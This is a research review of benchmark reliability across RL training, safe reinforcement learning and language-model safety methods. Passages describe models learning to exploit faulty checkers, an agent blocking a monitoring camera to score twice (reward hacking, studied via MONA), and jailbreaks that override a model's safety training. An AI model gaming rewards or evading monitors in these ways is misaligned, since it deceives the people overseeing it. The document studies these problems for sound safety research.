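*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, treats the question as still open. It lists a third explanation, based on the strength of the starting model. Proponents of this explanation argue that the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and they report gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the prompt affects the outcome. It reports that training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the strings. The same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

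Researchers can improve their tests without settling this dispute. Under all three explanations, the gain depends on what the starting model had already learned, so a result from one Qwen model on an old math test is weak evidence for a training method.

The starting model can also determine how much a faulty checker matters. A model can exploit a flaw in the checker only if it sometimes produces an answer that triggers it. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even after priming, while Qwen models of similar size did.

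### Baselines that start too low

The starting score of 49.4% is doubtful. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same untrained model solved 64.3% of MATH-500 in a standardized test.

In a 2025 post, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores for the same models. In most of the papers the starting score was too low, and in several the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly. They suggest that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could produce much of the reported gains without training.

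If we replace the untrained model's score of 49.4% with 64.3%, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. But the trained and untrained scores then come from different test procedures, and the procedure that adds 15 points to the untrained model's score might also raise the trained models' scores. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without re-running the trained models, so they showed that the size of the gains is uncertain, not that the gains are false. Their check also isn't independent of Hochlehnert and colleagues' work, since Prabhu worked on both.

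*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* shows how sensitive this model is to its prompt. Adding a block of meaningless placeholder text raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised it by 15.0. The paper also reports that its training results held up across several prompts, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Still, a paper that reports a 20-point gain on this model should show that the best available prompt doesn't achieve the same gain.

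No single prompt format is fair to every model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions did worse without their usual chat format, while Wu and colleagues found that the same format greatly lowered the scores of untrained Qwen models. A comparison that uses one format for both can therefore create an apparent gain. Sampling settings can even reverse a result. Verma's (2026) book on small-scale experiments, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a trained model that led by 16.7 points when it always chose the most probable next token, but trailed by 23.6 when it was allowed to reason at length first.

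### Thirty questions

Some of the tests are so small that chance can produce a respectable gain. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used when the trained models generated their answers. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, also changed scores by up to 15 points. Even averaged over seeds, one model's score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

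The team then re-tested published models under one procedure, with ten runs on each AIME test and three on MATH-500. These are some of the averages, with each starting model above the models trained from it:

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B** | 84.9 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 84.2 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 87.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
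| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 64.6 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 83.9 | 19.7 | 15.7 |

Open-RS3's developers had reported 46.7% on AIME 2024, but its average here was within about a point of its starting model's. Oat-Zero improved greatly on MATH-500 but not at all on AIME 2025, which was released after its starting model. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero improved on both the older and the newer tests, so reinforcement learning can produce gains that carry over to newer tests.

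Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that most models trained from R1-Distill did not improve significantly. That may be too harsh for at least one of them, STILL-3, which averaged 34.7% on AIME 2024, 6 points above its starting model. With ten runs each and the spread they report, that gain is about 2.6 standard errors, so the seeds alone probably don't explain it. However, STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025, and more runs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions. If a model could solve 30% of all problems of this kind, its expected score on a set of 30 would fall within about 16 points of 30% in 95% of such tests, assuming it either always or never solves each problem.

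Tu and colleagues compared 14 published scores with standardized re-tests and found that the published score was higher in eight cases and lower in six. On AIME 2024, however, it was higher for six of seven models. They compared scores, not gains over a starting model, and some of the original papers had used different sampling settings.

### How many training runs would show a small gain?

Testing one finished model many times doesn't show whether the training method would work as well again. For that, researchers have to repeat the training with new seeds. Verma uses a standard formula to estimate how often:

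*runs per method = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × σ² / Δ²*

Here *Δ* is the true difference between two methods and *σ* is the standard deviation of the score between training runs of the same method. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Verma assumes *σ* is 5 points, based on his own experiments. For a 5-point gain, the formula gives 7.84 × 2 × 25 / 25, or about 16 runs of each method. A 2-point gain requires about 99.

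The answer depends heavily on the assumed spread, as a comparison with a spread of 2 points shows:

| True gain | Runs per method, spread of 5 points | Runs per method, spread of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 3 |
| 3 points | 44 | 7 |
| 2 points | 99 | 16 |

The figure of 99 is therefore not a general rule for language models. A lab has to measure the spread in its own setup, which itself takes several runs. Larger tests help because small ones add noise to the measured spread. The formula accounts only for chance differences, not for unequal treatment such as a better prompt for one method.

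### Exploration methods for language models

The techniques that labs once compared on Montezuma's Revenge have returned in RLVR. Training tends to make a model's answers more alike, so the model may stop trying unusual approaches that would sometimes succeed. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many proposed remedies, including RND and bonuses for uncertain word choices, for answers that differ in meaning from the others, and for unfamiliar patterns inside the network.

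Researchers have compared some of these methods under shared conditions, often in papers that introduce one of them. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), which covers training on preferences between answers, tested its own bonus against three earlier ones using the same training procedure and two starting models. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) trained every method with GRPO and gave the baselines the improved prompt developed for its own method, so they were treated more fairly than most baselines are. It had to leave out some earlier methods that work only for single answers, not for agents that act over many steps. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) compared a bonus for unusual solutions with GRPO on two Qwen models and one OLMo model, which partly answers the objection to Qwen-only results.

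These comparisons can't be combined into a ranking because each uses different models, tasks and competing methods. Two controlled tests also suggest that a bonus may not help a model that already tries many approaches. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a search agent extra reward for finding a combination of documents that no other attempt in the batch had found, and kept all other settings the same. With many attempts per problem, the trained agent could solve four problems that it couldn't solve before training, but could no longer solve three others. Training without the bonus expanded its abilities more. The untrained model already made 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, so the bonus had little to add.

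*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding RND's bonus to the reward of DAPO, a successor to GRPO, lowered average math accuracy over three seeds. The researchers were promoting a different design, in which one model explores with the bonus and a second model learns from it. For several bonus weights, the second model did better than plain DAPO. So the effect of the same bonus formula depended on where in the training process they applied it.

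### One trained model on six coding benchmarks

The strongest recent counterexample to the worry about home suites comes from coding agents, which edit software and run commands until they consider a task finished. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by experts. They then tested it on six benchmarks made by other groups:

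| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) | Released after the training tasks were collected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | No |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | No |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | Yes |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | Yes |

Some of these gains are uncertain individually. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon represents four more tasks, and the gain on SWE-Bench Pro was not statistically significant. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so there are five independent sets of tasks. But the pooled gain across those five would be very unlikely if training had made no difference (p < 0.001), and the three newest sets alone also showed a significant gain (p = 0.004).

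The team also avoided several of the faults described above. They decided in advance which version of the trained model to test, tuned no hyperparameters on the benchmarks, and reported every benchmark they ran. On DeepSWE, the untrained model scored 26.5% in their own test, but they used the higher public score of 31.0% as the baseline. The model also improved on two benchmarks where the software connecting it to its tools differed from the software used in training.

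These results make it very unlikely that the gain depends on one benchmark or one set of tools. They also show that the training tasks were not copied from the four newer benchmarks. Kimi's earlier training could still have included some solutions, as Qwen's did for MATH-500, but Kimi's initial scores of 1 out of 74 and 0 out of 66 on the two newest Terminal-Bench versions give no sign of that.

The study is stronger evidence about one trained model than about the training method, because it covers a single training run. Its significance tests account for the limited number of tasks but not for variation between training runs. This may not matter much for the largest gains. The starting model has no training randomness, so comparing a trained model with it takes half as many runs as comparing two methods. If Verma's spread of 5 points applied here, one run would be enough to detect a gain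 of about 14 points, but nobody has reported the spread for a model of this size.

Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks, and they did not compare those tasks with anyone else's. They also credit their reward rule, which gives partial credit for each requirement met but nothing if the agent breaks a feature that used to work. Partial credit is sensible because an agent that completes a task 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 43% of groups, and it would learn nothing from those groups with a pass-or-fail reward. But they did not train Kimi on the same tasks with a pass-or-fail reward, so the study can't show how much partial credit contributed. They also did not train a second starting model to test whether the gain depends on Kimi.

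## Do safe reinforcement learning methods hold up in other labs' environments?

Most of the comparisons so far gave each method a single score per task. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second score, because the agent must earn reward while limiting unwanted behavior, such as hitting obstacles. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), one of the best-known methods in the field, kept close to its safety limits in the 2017 paper that introduced it. Two years later, it exceeded its safety limit on almost every task in a new benchmark suite that one of CPO's developers had helped build.

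### Maximizing reward under a limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, the environment returns a cost as well as a reward at each step. The cost is typically 1 if the agent did something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The aim is to

*maximize the average total reward, while keeping the average total cost at or below d*

where *d* is a limit that a person chooses. With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the agent may spend an average of 25 steps per episode doing something unsafe.

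Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost would be simpler, but the right penalty is hard to guess. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this with a four-legged robot. With a penalty of 1, the robot earned plenty of reward but incurred very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training, and never let it fall below zero:

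*new penalty = old penalty + α × (measured cost − d)*

If the cost is 35, the limit is 25 and *α* is 0.01, the penalty rises by 0.1. Once the cost drops below the limit, the penalty falls. Because the penalty rises only after the agent has broken the limit, the cost can overshoot. A large *α* can also make the agent too cautious.

CPO is meant to avoid the delay. It extends TRPO, the method that limits how far each update can move the policy, and each of its updates works roughly like this:

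1. The program estimates from recent experience how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost.
2. Among the changes that are small enough and keep the predicted cost within the limit, it chooses the one with the highest predicted reward.
3. If no such change exists, it ignores reward and chooses a change that lowers the cost.

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one ideal update can take the cost above the limit:

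*largest possible excess = √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²*

Here *δ* is the permitted size of the update, *γ* is the discount factor, and *ε* measures how much the new policy's actions differ in cost from the old policy's, in the state where they differ most. With the paper's settings (*δ* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.995), the excess can be up to 5,600 times *ε*, while the limits in the experiments were 10 or less. The proof therefore gives little assurance in practice, and the evidence for CPO is mainly experimental.

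### CPO's results in 2017 and 2019

The 2017 experiments used two tasks. In Circle, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In Gather, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The team paired these tasks with a simple point-shaped robot, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, in five combinations.

CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations. A Lagrangian baseline usually ended within the limit but often overshot or overcorrected along the way. To make the comparison fairer, Achiam and colleagues gave the baseline the same kind of policy update as CPO and reported the better of two values of *α*. In four of the combinations, however, they measured a modified cost, which added a learned estimate of the chance that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. This was reasonable because both methods were set up to limit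 the modified cost, but it isn't the cost a user would care about most.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite for measuring progress toward agents that respect safety constraints while they train. A robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, and the layout changes in every episode. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared CPO with two Lagrangian baselines on 18 of these tasks, with a cost limit of 25. Joshua Achiam had been the first author of the CPO paper, so a preference for a rival method is an unlikely explanation for what they found:

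| | Return | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (no limit) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO (no limit) | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Return is total reward, and violation is how far the cost exceeds 25. Both are relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost. CPO removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, so by their rule both Lagrangian methods beat CPO. They say this contradicts the 2017 result.

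Each average covers 54 runs, three seeds on each of 18 tasks, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. Ray and colleagues infer that the new tasks are harder than the old ones and that CPO's approximations break down on them. But they also left out the learned estimate of future danger that CPO used in 2017. The 2017 paper reported that CPO nearly kept to its limits without that estimate, so leaving it out is probably not the whole explanation, although doing so may have mattered less on the older tasks. Ray and colleagues also tuned each class of methods by hand and warned that the results don't represent the best any of the methods could do.

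The averages also hide that none of the three methods learned to do the task safely on the hardest robot, the four-legged Doggo. The Lagrangian methods were safe but had almost no return. TRPO-Lagrangian had a violation of 0.02 and a return of 0.05, and PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero. CPO had a return of 0.55, but its violation of 1.07 was slightly worse than that of PPO with no limit.

### Do later suites agree?

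Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) at Carnegie Mellon University found broadly the same pattern. In *GUARD*, they tested seven safe methods with the same TRPO base and network size. They compared three families of methods on four representative tasks and concluded that Lagrangian methods were the safest, followed by CPO and a variant of it. CPO sacrificed safety to keep its reward high, especially with complicated robots, which the group describes as an exact match for the Safety Gym results.

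This agreement is useful but not fully independent, because GUARD builds on Safety Gym and reuses some of its tasks. Zhao and colleagues also set the cost limit to zero. Since the cost can't be negative, the penalty in a standard Lagrangian method can then only rise during training. This favors safety over reward and may have contributed to the ranking.

GUARD's ranking of the third family is less clear. These "hierarchical" methods add a layer that corrects any action the policy proposes that looks unsafe. Zhao and colleagues rank them last for safety in one passage, but in another say they reduce cost better than CPO and the Lagrangian methods. The choice of robot may explain the conflict. The hierarchical methods did well on both reward and safety with robot arms, where the Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward, but they failed to learn safe behavior with the ant.

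*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, adds evidence that the code matters too. Its developers ran CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian in three codebases and divided the average reward by the average cost, so higher is better:

| Codebase | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| SafePO (the developers' own) | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Safety Starter Agents | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.17 | 0.46 |

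CPO is slightly ahead in the developers' own code and well behind in the other two. The developers also compared codebases for PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, and all four methods did best in SafePO. SafePO may simply be better code, but, as with PPO on Atari, a weak codebase could make a rival method look much better than CPO.

The ratio is also an odd measure of safety because it ignores the cost limit. An agent with a reward of 30 and a cost of 50 scores 0.6, while one with a reward of 10 and a cost of 20 scores 0.5, even though only the second stays within a limit of 25. The ratio therefore doesn't show which method a user with a strict limit should choose.

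### A reversal on one task

*CRAX*, released in June 2026, did not include CPO, but it shows how a single shared setting can reverse a ranking of safe methods. In its Point Push task, a simple robot has to push a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. The developers trained four methods on it with three learning rates, using three seeds each and a cost limit of 25. PPOLag is PPO-Lagrangian, and PPOPID is a version that adjusts the penalty more responsively. P3O raises a penalty while the agent is over the limit, and FOCOPS restricts each policy update, somewhat as CPO does. Each cell gives the reward, with the cost in parentheses:

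| Method | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0005 (default) | Learning rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 10.1 (24.7) | 25.3 (24.6) | 51.4 (25.1) |
| PPOPID | 8.5 (25.0) | 31.4 (25.2) | 58.4 (24.7) |
| P3O | 20.9 (25.8) | 34.0 (25.3) | 60.2 (25.3) |
| FOCOPS | 49.8 (24.6) | 50.3 (24.2) | 47.7 (24.9) |

FOCOPS has more than twice the reward of any other method at the lowest learning rate, but the lowest reward at the highest rate. Its reward hardly changes between the two, and the ranking reverses because the other three methods learn much more at the higher rate. Their costs stay within one unit of the limit throughout, so they did not gain reward by becoming much less safe.

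The ranking changes again if methods that exceed the limit of 25 are disqualified. At the highest learning rate, PPOLag and P3O are just over it, which leaves only PPOPID in first place and FOCOPS in second. With three seeds, though, an excess of 0.1 or 0.3 could easily be luck.

PPO's clipping range has this effect too. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the other three methods to between 81 and 82 on the same task. FOCOPS has no clipping range, but changing one of its own settings raised it to 71, in a longer run. The main *CRAX* results use default settings taken from robot tasks without safety limits, and in those results FOCOPS wins Point Push at all three difficulty levels. A user who tuned every method might well choose a different method. On the other two tasks in the sweep, however, FOCOPS had the highest reward at all three learning rates, so its lead there is more robust.

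### Two scores leave more room for choice

When each method has a single score, a lab can still choose the tasks and the settings, but the higher score wins. When each method has two, somebody also has to decide how much safety is worth. In the Safety Gym results, CPO has more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian and also more violation, so neither is better on both. Suppose a lab combines them like this:

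*overall score = return − w × violation*

The two methods tie when 0.78 − 0.59*w* equals 0.33 − 0.02*w*, at a *w* of about 0.8. CPO wins at any smaller weight and TRPO-Lagrangian at any larger one. The data don't determine the right weight, so a lab that sees the results before choosing a weight can pick one that favors its own method and give a respectable reason for it.

A fixed cost limit removes the weight but creates a sharp cutoff. In its main results, *CRAX* names a winner for each of eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The winner is the method with the highest reward among those with a cost below 25. On the easiest version of Point Goal, for example, FOCOPS earned 37.2 and PPOLag 34.3, but PPOLag won because its cost was 24.9 and FOCOPS's was 25.1. If we apply a limit of 26 to the published results, three of the 24 winners change. FOCOPS drops from six wins to five, and CRPO,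 another safe method, rises from three to five.

The ranking also depends on how the results are summarized. P3O won most often (eight times) but kept to the limit in only 71% of cases. PPOLag kept to it in 96% but won only twice. Ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, also won twice, where the limit was too loose to matter. FOCOPS came second on both measures, so it would come first by average rank. If a lab counted violations during training instead of at the end, P3O would look worse, because it exceeded the limit more than PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS did on most of the easiest tasks.

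Researchers who introduce a new method sometimes write their own rule for which results to highlight. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which tests its method on *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks, highlights the best reward only among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%, and the best safety only among methods with a positive reward. The second condition is sensible because it excludes agents that are safe only because they do nothing. But the 50% threshold is arbitrary, and a stricter one might change which methods are highlighted.

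Agents that do nothing are a problem in these comparisons. On the hardest version of *CRAX*'s Spider Lift task, a six-legged robot has to walk without letting certain feet touch the floor. PPOLag, PPOPID, FOCOPS and CRPO all earned a reward of 0.0 and stayed far below the safety limit, so each counts as safe. P3O won with a reward of 0.1. Ordinary PPO earned 15.6 but went far over the limit.

### Zero cheating after very little training

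The same difficulty affects tests of methods against reward hacking, in which an agent gains reward in ways its designers did not intend. One such method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), trains the agent to look only one or a few steps ahead and replaces the usual reward with the approval of an overseer who considers long-term consequences. If cheating requires a preparatory step that brings reward only later, the agent has no reason to take that step unless the overseer approves of it.

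Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined one of the three environments from the original MONA paper. The agent works on a small grid while a camera monitors it. It is supposed to complete a simple task once, but by blocking the camera it can score twice. These are the main results:

| | Cheated | Behaved as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (original data) | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
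| MONA with exact approval (original data) | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA with learned approval (best new run) | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data the original team released. Heath confirmed that the data match the published claim but did not repeat the full training runs, so these rows are not an independent replication. The new experiments replaced the exact overseer with simple classifiers that learn to predict whether an action leads to intended behavior or to cheating. This substitution is useful to test because nobody has a perfect overseer in practice. But the new runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 steps, and most used a single seed.

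In the best new run, the agent never cheated, just as with exact approval, but this is very weak evidence that learned approval prevents cheating. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, or about 30 full episodes of 50 steps each. To cheat, it has to block the camera and then score twice, which is unlikely for an agent that can rarely complete the task once. After so little training, an agent would probably not cheat even with a useless safety method. Heath likewise notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

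The agent did complete the task in 11.9% of cases, always honestly. That is slightly better evidence for the method than complete failure, but the honest solution takes fewer steps than the dishonest one, so an agent may well find it first and learn to cheat later. Ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps would be a more informative baseline. If that agent cheated often and the one with learned approval didn't, that would be some evidence that the approval helped. Comparing the short run with an ordinary agent that trained about 650 times as long can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of stopping early.

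## How far do a lab's own tests support its claims about language-model safety?

The results for CPO and MONA depended on the environment and the length of training. A lab that proposes a way to make language models safer makes even more choices. It chooses a failure, such as flattering the user or helping with a dangerous request, and a model that shows it. It writes or borrows prompts that bring the failure out, then counts how often the failure still occurs with its own technique and with each of a few rivals. If a newly discovered failure has no common benchmark, the lab can hardly avoid designing the test itself. But its choice of model, failure, prompts or rivals could then give it the advantage that authors have in their own tests.

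Defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, have repeatedly looked strong in their developers' tests and failed when other researchers attacked them. Buchka and colleagues counted how often methods in biology do worse in later tests, but nobody appears to have done the same for safety techniques in general. Most of the evidence comes from running particular techniques through a common test.

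### Sparse autoencoders against simple prompting

Each layer of a language model represents every word fragment in the text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, stands for one understandable concept, such as baseball or the Golden Gate Bridge. They could then monitor a feature that stands for deception, or raise or lower a feature's value to change what the model does, which they call steering.

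Earlier tests of steering covered only a few methods on a small scale. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, put a much wider range through the same test on two of Google's Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. The model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes a concept into its answers. Another language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: the presence of the concept, how well the answer follows the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

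*overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)*

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 reduces it to 0. A method therefore can't score well by filling the answer with the concept if the answer doesn't address the question.

A second test measured how well each method detects a concept in a text. Its score, the AUROC, is the chance that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are some of the averages:

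| Method | What it uses | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A request in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | A small trained edit to the activations | 0.741 | Not tested |
| LoRA | A small set of added, trained weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Average activations with the concept, minus those without | 0.239 | 0.942 |
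| Sparse autoencoder | The feature labeled with the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | A trained weight for each activation | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the sparse autoencoder at steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but did worse than the sparse autoencoder at steering, so which method is better at handling concepts depends heavily on the test.

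Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 in the *AxBench* paper, and some of them had earlier developed LoReFT, so both methods were tested on a benchmark built by their own developers. This is a reason for caution about ReFT-r1's lead over the other activation-based methods, but not for doubting the main result, because nobody on the team had a stake in prompting.

The sparse autoencoder was at a disadvantage because it had learned its features without labeled examples, while the other trained methods got 144 per concept. When the team used those examples to pick a better feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. The team also acknowledged that poor machine-written feature labels accounted for at least part of the weak performance.

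Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on the labels by matching features to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts. They kept only the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several forums, the sparse autoencoder now came close to LoRA's score in *AxBench*, though it still trailed prompting.

The near tie with LoRA is doubtful, because LoRA's score came from *AxBench*'s concepts and the new scores came from popular topics such as baseball. Prompting also did better on the new topics, which suggests they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen's stronger evidence comes from the ratings that measured only whether the concept was present. On these ratings, the sparse autoencoder was far behind prompting with the old labels and mostly caught up with the new ones. Both methods were tested on the same topics in each case, so bad labels had probably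 held the sparse autoencoder back. The result still covers only selected features, and someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept may not find a good feature for it.

*AxBench* also doesn't test whether steering works when prompts fail, which is when safety researchers most want it. Prompting works well on a cooperative model with ordinary instructions, but a jailbreak can override a prompt. A method that loses to prompting on *AxBench* could still be useful in such cases, although its supporters would have to show that separately.

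### A negative result from the tool's own makers

Google DeepMind built the sparse autoencoders used in both studies, and its researchers reported disappointing results of their own in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, including those disguised by jailbreaks. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training examples.

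A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A detector based on a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training data. A detector using about 20 features could, but it performed clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. These researchers had invested heavily in the tool, so bias against it is unlikely to explain the results.

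The comparison slightly favored the probe in one respect, because the team had used the features to clean the data. They noticed from the features that only the harmless examples contained questions, and removed such clues. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to look for question marks. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found such flaws about as well with simple methods. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, and in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" several times, until they found a stronger baseline and the gains disappeared.

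Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind post, argued that the detection task was a poor test because even a perfect sparse autoencoder, one that split the activations completely into understandable concepts, might not help a detector cope with new prompts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the team had changed its mind because of many failures, and that harmful intent was a task worth caring about. Both points seem right. The experiment is good evidence that a probe is the better detector when people can label examples of the problem. It provides much less evidence about finding problems that nobody has thought of, because nobody could label examples of them to train a probe.

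A developer's own measure of quality can also mislead. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs the original activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs captured about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. A new design could therefore score better on reconstruction without recovering more of the true features, which is what safety researchers want from it.

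### Probes on new models and new prompts

Linear probes come closest to a technique that kept working under new conditions. The DeepMind probe kept its accuracy on new jailbreaks, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested whether probes still work when the model changes. In four model families, a probe trained on the base model stayed about as accurate on two successors, one trained for reasoning and one for chat. This is useful because developers update their models often and would like to keep their monitors.

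The probes clearly beat a detector based only on words when tested on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On a prompt set from another source, they lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A cutoff chosen on one data set also did not transfer to another.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms, because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Suppose harmless prompts score 1 to 3 on one data set and harmful ones 5 to 7, so a lab flags everything above 4. On a second data set, harmless prompts score 5 to 6 and harmful ones 7 to 9. The ranking is still perfect, but the old cutoff flags every prompt. A lab that claims its probe "transfers" therefore needs to specify whether the model or the prompts changed, and whether it kept the cutoff.

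### What safety benchmarks measure

A shared benchmark keeps a technique's developer from choosing the test, but it helps only if its scores reflect safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models scored higher, so a lab could present gains in general ability as progress in safety.

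Comparing the same model with and without a technique avoids most of this problem. When the models differ, a reader can compare a model's safety score with the score expected for its ability. If models of similar ability usually score 80 on a safety test and one with a new technique scores 83, the technique may account for only 3 points of its 20-point gain over the lab's previous, weaker model, which scored 63. The correlations in *Safetywashing* come from 2024 models and benchmarks and may have changed since.

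Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks. They found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks with fixed triggers, such as a standard list of jailbreaks, while two test for entirely unforeseen behavior. Most (79%) rely on pass or fail rates, and only 36 distinguish more severe harm from less severe harm.

A pass rate also ignores how often users make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

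*estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind*

They illustrate it with refusal rates for the model Claude 3 Haiku and a collection of real chatbot conversations. For two of the four categories, their printed results don't follow from the formula, so the last column here is recalculated from their inputs:

| Kind of request | Not refused in the test | Share of real requests | Estimated frequency per million requests |
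|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

This weighting can reverse a comparison between two techniques. If technique A halves the failures on violence and technique B halves those on sexual content, A looks better in a test with equally many prompts of each kind. It removes 9.7 percentage points of failures from its category, while B removes 7.6 from its own. But when the categories are weighted by their share of real requests, B prevents about 4,500 failures per million requests and A about 770. Neither count includes severity, and a rare failure may do far more harm than a common one. Which technique ranks higher therefore depends on a judgment about harm, which benchmark designers usually make without explaining it. Of the 36 benchmarks that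 grade severity, only 14 give a principled reason for their grades.

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who said they didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry described internal testing that draws on user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. That developer considered a prompt valid only until someone shared it, because models would soon train on anything public.

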